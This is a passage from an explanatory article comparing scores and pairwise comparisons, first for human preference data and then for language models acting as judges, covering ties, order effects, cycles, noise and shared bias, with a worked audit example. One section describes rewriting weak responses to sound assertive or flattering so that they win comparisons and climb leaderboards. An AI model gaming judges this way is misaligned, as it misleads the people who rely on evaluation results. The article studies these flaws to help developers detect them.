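Adding strength to the direct comparisons barely changed the Arena-Hard result, which was 52.9% with weights and 52.6% with margins. This is weaker evidence against Whitfill and Slocum than it first appears, because NVIDIA's scale measured something different from theirs. It shows how far apart two responses are but gives little information about how much the prompt matters. Under NVIDIA's instructions, a response was "much better" if it was correct and the other was wrong, whether the prompt concerned a medicine or a crossword. Whitfill and Slocum also used a much smaller model and reported win rates below 6%.

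### Collecting both formats

Wang and colleagues got their best reward model by training on ratings first and comparisons second. The reverse order scored 92.2%, lower than training on ratings alone. They attribute the lower score to a mismatch in range. Ratings ran from 0 to 4, but a model trained on comparisons produced rewards from about −35 to 5, so it made very large errors when they began training it to predict ratings.

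Combining ratings and comparisons improved results on RewardBench by less than a point. Fageot and colleagues found much larger benefits in their simulations, which focused on the top items. The simulations used 100 items, a few of them far better than the rest, and a comparison cost three or eight times as much as a rating. Their method used the ratings to choose which items to compare. To put both formats on one scale, it treated each rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of middling quality.

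In the most favourable case, the top-weighted correlation with true quality rose from around 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with a mixture. Almost any split worked, as long as each format got at least a tenth of the budget. But that budget was enough for 100,000 ratings, or a thousand per item, which no real project would collect. The simulation with comparisons alone had no ratings to show which items were worth comparing, so it used random pairs. Some of the benefit may come from choosing pairs well rather than from using two formats.

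For long responses, reading time is a more practical reason to collect both ratings and comparisons. Once an annotator has read two responses carefully, rating each and making a graded comparison takes little extra time. However, the annotator's second answer may simply repeat the first. Splitting the questions between annotators avoids this, but then two people have to read both responses.

### Which format to use

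A developer who wants to block every response below some standard of safety can't rely on comparisons alone, however accurate they are, because one response can be better than another even when both are dangerous. A reward model trained on comparisons has the same weakness, because comparisons determine only the gaps between rewards, not the reward at which a response becomes acceptable. On RewardBench, the rewards from NVIDIA's best model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response with a reward of −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. A model trained on ratings predicts numbers on the original scale, where 0 means "not helpful" and 4 means "perfectly helpful", so a fixed cut-off is meaningful.

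In the other cases, a developer can defer the choice by recording the winner and the strength of the preference separately, then testing on held-out data whether the strengths are useful.

| Purpose or constraint | Format | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking responses to one prompt | Direct comparisons | Only the order matters, and a coarse rating scale hides small differences in ties. |
| Trading off improvements across prompts | Graded comparisons on a scale of importance, such as willingness to pay, or questions about which of two improvements matters more | Plain comparisons count a trivial improvement and a vital one as one win each. |
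| Setting an absolute safety threshold | Ratings against written criteria | The winner of a comparison can still be unsafe, and rewards learned from comparisons have no fixed zero. |
| A small budget | Graded comparisons | Reading takes most of the time, and naming a strength adds only about 6–10%. The developer can ignore the strengths if they turn out to be noise. |
| Many raters with different scales | Direct comparisons, with any strengths ranked only within each rater's answers | Differences in leniency don't affect the winner, but one person's points or dollars may not equal another's. |

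## Choosing scores or comparisons when a language model is the judge

Training a reward model takes thousands of human judgements. Many developers instead ask a general-purpose language model to judge responses, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. They use these judges to rank systems on leaderboards, pick the best of several responses to a prompt, and check the steps of automated agents.

In the pointwise protocol, the judge sees a prompt and one response and scores the response, for instance from 1 to 10. In the pairwise protocol, it sees the prompt and two responses and picks the better one, or calls a tie if the instructions allow it. A score is a rating, and a pairwise verdict is a direct comparison. Comparing the scores of two responses gives a converted comparison.

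The data-processing inequality doesn't apply when a language model gives scores and pairwise verdicts in separate prompts, because the model doesn't compute the verdict from the scores. The prompt for the verdict contains both responses and neither score, and each score comes from another prompt with only one of the responses. We can check this by reading the prompts, whereas with people we can only guess whether a comparison draws on the same judgement as a pair of ratings.

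Scoring and direct comparison often lead to different verdicts. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, had language models judge 10,800 pairs of responses both ways, with scores from 1 to 5. The verdicts conflicted for 23% of pairs with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, 28% with GPT-4o and 37% with the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B. These figures include pairs that tied under only one method, so outright reversals were rarer.

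### Ties between close candidates

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied systems that generate several responses to a prompt and let a judge pick one. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference labels overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from prompts whose four responses were all good or all bad, and recognising those prompts doesn't help the judge choose among the four. Picking the response with the highest score achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have made.

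Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, and two thirds of the pairs tied. Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs directly.

| Result on the same 7,000 pairs | Scores | Direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference, untied pairs | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement, counting ties as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
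| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of these pairs, the scores tied although the reference labels favoured one response. The direct comparisons were right 78.5% of the time on those pairs. A verdict made from two equal scores could be right only half the time, so the direct comparisons can't be a garbling of the scores, which is a clear counterexample to premise 4.

Comparisons are not necessarily better for larger sets. Landesberg also ran a small test in which the judge compared all six pairs among four responses. Recovery was 12% with comparisons and 26% with scores for GPT-4.1 mini (100 prompts), and 69% and 80% for GPT-5 (40 prompts). The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. GPT-5's scores recovered only 21% in the main experiment, so those 40 prompts were hardly typical, but the result is a good reason to test a judge on the number of candidates it will evaluate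 in practice.

*PersEvalBench* (2026) had five judges assess 403 pairs of responses in which only one response made appropriate use of what the system knew about the user. Scores from 1 to 5 put the better response ahead in 63.0% of pairs, tied in 35.9%, and put the worse response ahead in 1.1%. Direct comparisons were right 89.0% of the time. With ties broken at random, the scores would be right 81% of the time, so comparisons were more accurate overall. But when the scores differed, they were right 98% of the time. A developer could therefore use the scores when they differ and run a comparison only when they tie. On these pairs, that rule would be right at least 88% of the time, even if every mistaken comparison fell on a tied pair, and probably more often.

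The usual remedy for ties is to use the probabilities behind the score. Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each number it could write, and these give an average:

expected score = Σ s × P(s).

Suppose a judge gives response A a 70% chance of a 4 and a 30% chance of a 5, and response B a 70% chance of a 4 and a 30% chance of a 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the expected scores are 4.3 and 3.7. When Wang, Song and colleagues used expected scores instead of the most likely ones, conflicts between scores and comparisons fell from 23% to 17% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 28% to 26% for GPT-4o. Also switching to a 100-point scale lowered GPT-4o's rate to 24% but raised Llama's slightly.

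Some providers don't reveal these probabilities. A developer can instead ask for several scores and average them, which costs more. In a test on 500 prompts, Landesberg found that averaging five scores cut ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

### Attention to whatever differs

A judge that sees two responses together can notice small differences in quality, but it can also be swayed by differences that don't matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), using responses to the 80 questions in MT-Bench. They recorded which response each judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts. The rewritten response won about 35% of the time when judges compared the two responses, and about 9% of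 the time when they scored each one. Results were similar for all four judges, two Llama and two Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

A low flip rate doesn't necessarily make a judge good, since a judge that gave every response a 4 would have a flip rate of zero. Tripathi and colleagues answer this objection well with a second test, which used 400 instructions that each contained three formatting rules. A program could check the rules, so the right answer was known. When the response that broke the rules was rewritten assertively, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two rules, while scores stayed about as accurate as before. When both responses followed every rule, the scores tied 85–93% of the time, but the comparisons tied only 2–7% of the time, although the judge was allowed to declare a tie.

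In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found that whether scores or comparisons work better depends on the pairs of responses being judged. They used 1,131 human judgements of ordinary MT-Bench pairs, and 319 adversarial pairs in which one response looked polished but didn't follow the instruction.

| Judge | Ordinary pairs, scores | Ordinary pairs, comparisons | Adversarial pairs, scores | Adversarial pairs, comparisons |
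|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Comparisons were more accurate than scores on ordinary pairs, but less accurate on adversarial ones. The advantage of scores on adversarial pairs shrank from 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 to 2 for GPT-4o, or about six pairs. Stronger judges may be harder to distract. But all of these models are old, and the trend may not have continued in newer ones.

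Jeong and colleagues read the judge's explanations for 100 mistaken verdicts and found that 64 correctly described what was wrong with the response it chose. Their remedy is to have the judge assess each response in a separate call, then compare the two with both assessments in the prompt. This raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on adversarial pairs from 68% to 78%. Accuracy was only 69% when the judge wrote the same kind of assessments with both responses in view, so assessing the responses separately seems to matter more than writing the assessments. On ordinary pairs, the remedy lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 3 percentage points.

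The vulnerability of comparisons to assertive wording matters most where developers can exploit it. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on a small leaderboard to sound more assertive. Those models rose sharply when the ranking was based on comparisons and moved less when it was based on scores. The risk is lower for a developer choosing among its own system's responses, unless it also trains the system on the judge's verdicts.

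### Small score gaps and confident verdicts

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini each judge 29 pairs of good responses, comparing each pair 50 times and scoring each response 50 times. The average gap between the two responses' mean scores was 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1 mini. The judges still picked winners in the comparisons, but on average 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for that pair, and for about a quarter of the pairs more than 20% did.

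Yagubyan concludes that forced choices amplify differences that don't exist, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The significance test checked whether one model's responses scored higher than the other's across all 29 questions. If the first model's responses were clearly better on half the questions and the second's on the other half, the test would find no significant difference.

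The gaps are small but probably not all noise. Repeated scores for the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the gap between two averages of 50 scores has a standard error of about 0.12. A gap of 0.36 is three times that. With one score per response, a gap of 0.36 would come out in the right direction only about 66% of the time, ignoring rounding. The comparisons matched their own majority about 86% of the time.

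Two things could make verdicts steadier than scores. The judge may detect a real difference more easily when it sees both responses, as in Landesberg's tied pairs, or it may react consistently to something irrelevant, as in the rewritten responses. Yagubyan's experiment had no human labels for its pairs, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Order effects

A pairwise judge may also favour whichever response comes first or second. Researchers measure this in two ways that are easy to confuse. The net lean is how far the first response's share of wins is from half when the judge sees every pair in both orders. The other measure is the share of verdicts that change when the order does.

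In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the strongest judges had the smallest net lean toward one position, at 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. But in *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in responses, 27–32% of the verdicts by those two strongest judges changed when the responses were swapped. The tasks were different, but the results would be compatible even on the same task. If half the unstable verdicts go to the first response and half to the second, the net lean is zero, but a developer who used only one order would still get many arbitrary verdicts.

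The position a model favours can also vary between studies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), when Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on summaries depended on the order, they favoured the second position 794 times and the first position once. *Reliability without Validity* reports a net lean of only 4 points for the same model. *BayesJudge* also finds that GPT-4o mini favours the second position, while Yagubyan reports that it favours the first.

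Yagubyan's finding is hard to interpret because the order was random on every trial. If "A" means the first response shown, a judge that always picked the better response would pick A about half the time. If "A" means the response that GPT-4o mini wrote, a majority for A doesn't show whether position affected the judge's choices.

Testing a judge on two identical responses can fail to reveal that the order of the responses affects its verdicts. The judges tested this way in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) called every identical pair a tie, but their verdicts depended on the order when one response contained something that looked like a citation.

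The standard remedy is to run each comparison in both orders. According to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), an evaluation that doesn't balance the order has a bias 1.23 times as large as the typical difference it is meant to detect. Many developers then call a tie whenever the two verdicts disagree, which can discard a lot of data. In *WARP* (2026), this rule produced ties on 46% of pairs for Claude Sonnet 4.

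Wang, Song and colleagues instead add up the probabilities from the two orders. Suppose the judge gives A a 70% chance of winning, B 20% and a tie 10% when A comes first, and 40%, 50% and 10% when A comes second. Under the usual rule this is a tie, because the two orders favor different answers. But the totals are 1.1 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for a tie, so A wins. Adding the probabilities raised GPT-4o's agreement with reference verdicts from 78.7% to 81.5%. Part of that gain may come simply from the new rule producing fewer ties, since a tie counted as wrong whenever the reference verdict had a winner.

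Consistency scores also need a chance baseline. *mimeo* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 gave the same verdict in both orders for 54–88% of pairs, depending on the test, and points out that 50% isn't the chance level for a judge that can call ties. A judge that picks at random, choosing A 40% of the time, B 40% and a tie 20%, would give the same verdict in both orders 36% of the time. A judge that always called a tie would be perfectly consistent but would never show which item is better.

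How much order effects matter depends on whether the verdicts are used individually or combined into a ranking. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six judges compare the difficulty of 200 school reading texts that teachers had already compared. GPT-5.4 mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 96% of the pairs furthest apart in the teachers' results, but only 66% of the closest pairs. Gemma 3 4B changed 78% of its verdicts when the order changed. Even so, the ranking built from its comparisons correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, against 0.69 for GPT-5.4 nano, which changed only 22%.

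Mistakes on close pairs do little damage to a long ranking, because swapping two neighbours barely changes it. They can do more damage when the judge is choosing among four similar responses, because every pair may be close.

### Cycles and ties

A judge's pairwise verdicts can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but comparisons derived from its scores can't, because numbers always have an order. This is true even of scores drawn at random, so the absence of cycles doesn't show that the scores are accurate.

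True cycles seem to be rare. Brocai and Becker looked at sets of three texts or essays and found that, for all six judges, 0.0% of the sets contained cycles, to one decimal place. Most of the inconsistencies they found involved ties, where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. This pattern need not be a mistake. If A, B and C have qualities of 6.2, 5.6 and 5.0, a judge that can detect only differences of at least a full point will give these verdicts.

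As Brocai and Becker describe, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) handles inconsistent verdicts by comparing every pair and fitting a Bradley–Terry model. Adding the probabilities from both orders also helps. In *TrustJudge*, this reduced the share of four-response sets containing an inconsistency from 12% to 3% for GPT-4o. Neither remedy helps if the judge uses a different criterion for each pair, such as accuracy for A and B but style for B and C. The fitted scores would then hide a problem with the instructions.

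Even when the instructions allow ties, a judge may still pick a winner. The judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested rarely called ties, even for responses that followed the rules equally well. A developer can instead call a tie whenever the gap between the judge's probabilities for the two responses is below some threshold, and set the threshold using pairs that people consider equal.

### Noise and shared bias

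Repeating a comparison and taking the majority verdict reduces noise. In Yagubyan's experiment, a single comparison matched the majority verdict of 50 in 86.6% of cases. A majority of 3 matched it about 90% of the time, and a majority of 11 about 95%. For the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 comparisons.

Taking the majority of repeated verdicts makes a judge more consistent, but it makes the judge less accurate on pairs where it is usually wrong. If a judge is right 80% of the time on some pair, and its errors are independent, the majority of 11 verdicts is right 99% of the time. If the judge instead prefers the worse response 60% of the time because it is longer, the majority of 11 verdicts is right only 25% of the time, and the majority of 51 only 7%.

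The same caution applies to reliability figures. *Ask Which, Not How Good* estimates how reliably a benchmark with a single judge could tell systems apart if it had unlimited questions. The reliability levels off at 0.62 with a generic scoring prompt and 0.80 with MT-Bench's own scoring prompt, but reaches 0.99 with comparisons in both orders. This is strong evidence that comparisons are less noisy, but it doesn't show that they pick the better system, because a judge that always preferred the more assertive system would also be very reliable.

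Swapping the order of the answers removes only the bias that depends on order. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between an English answer and one in another language. They averaged over both orders for every judge except GPT-5.1. When the question was in English, most judges still favoured the English answer, whether or not it was correct. They note that earlier research found a similar bias in scores. If scores and comparisons share a bias, their agreement is not evidence that they are correct.

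Scores can also be badly biased when the judge marks each answer on its own. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four judges, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, marked 224 answers from real high-school mathematics exams. The judges were at least two points away from the expert's mark in 26–49% of cases. A second human marker, who checked 50 of the answers, was never that far off. The most common kind among Gemini 3 Pro's 64 large errors was giving partial credit where the human marker gave none. Unlike uniform leniency, leniency towards particular kinds of mistake changes the ranking as well as the scores.

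### Using pairs to train a judge that scores

A developer who needs a yes-or-no answer about one response can't use a pairwise judge directly, but can use pairs in training. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, started with responses labelled as meeting or failing a criterion, such as containing no invented facts. For each one, a language model wrote a second response that was as similar as possible but deserved the opposite label. Another model checked each pair in both orders. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on both single responses and pairs, and tested it only on single responses.

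| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average F1 score over six criteria |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 |
| Single responses only | 87.9 |
| Both | 90.4 |

The F1 score combines how many cases a judge catches with how many false alarms it raises, and 100 is perfect. Training on pairs alone barely helped, which makes sense because a comparison doesn't show where the pass mark lies. Pairs combined with labelled single responses can show which feature decides the label, because the two responses in a pair differ in little else. Some of the extra 2.5 points could also come from training on more responses rather than from the pairing.

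The trained judge also beat Gemini 3.6 Flash (78.6) and GPT 5.6 (76.1), but those models were not trained on how each dataset applies its criterion. The fairest conclusion is that a small judge trained for one narrow task can beat a much larger one given only the instructions.

### An audit with 100 pairs

Neither scores nor comparisons are reliably better across judges and tasks. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference between the two overall. Many of its judges gave every reply the same score, which made their scores useless for ranking. Qwen 2.5 72B, however, judged coherence better with scores than with comparisons. Developers therefore need to check their own judge, prompt and task, and 100 pairs are enough to reveal large problems.

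1. Draw 100 pairs at random from the responses the judge will really face. Adding obviously bad responses flatters any judge. In Landesberg's data, it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82.
2. Score all 200 responses separately, and compare each pair in both orders. Call a comparison undecided if the winner changes with the order.
3. Cross-tabulate the converted comparisons against the direct ones.
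4. Ask people who haven't seen the judge's verdicts to pick the better response in every pair on which the formats disagree, and in a random sample of the pairs on which they agree.
5. Run both formats several more times on the disagreements. Those that disappear were probably noise.

Suppose the third step gives these invented counts.

| | Comparison picks A | Comparison picks B | Comparison undecided |
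|---|---|---|---|
| A has the higher score | 30 | 6 | 4 |
| B has the higher score | 5 | 27 | 3 |
| Scores tie | 9 | 8 | 8 |

Scores and comparisons produce the same winner in 57 of the 100 pairs and opposite winners in 11. Only the comparison produces a winner in 17 pairs, only the scores do in 7, and neither does in 8. People label all 35 pairs where the two formats give different results, along with 20 of the 57 pairs where they produce the same winner.

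| Group | Pairs labelled | Scores right | Comparison right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite winners | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Only the comparison picks a winner | 17 | – | 13 |
| Only the scores pick a winner | 7 | 5 | – |
| Same winner | 20 | 17 | 17 |

When the scores tie, the comparison is right 13 times out of 17. Coin tosses would do that well only about 2.5% of the time, so the comparison probably contains information that the scores lost. When the formats pick opposite winners, the scores are right 8 times out of 11, which coin tosses would match or beat about 11% of the time. That is too weak to prove a bias, but the developer should read the eight pairs the comparison got wrong. If the longer response usually won those comparisons, the next test is to pad some good short responses and see whether they start winning.

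Pairs with the same winner add equally to both totals, so only the pairs where the two formats disagree can show which is better. If coin tosses settle the undecided pairs, the scores are right on an average of 21.5 of the 35 disagreements and the comparisons on 19.5, which is no real difference. Using the scores when they differ and the comparison when they tie gets 26 right. The developer picked this rule after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new pairs.

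In the last row, both formats were wrong on 3 of the 20 sampled agreements. This suggests about 9 such errors among the 57, though with so small a sample the true rate could be from 3% to 38%. Switching formats would not fix these errors. If the three wrong winners have something in common, such as being in English or sounding confident, the developer should change the instructions or the judge.
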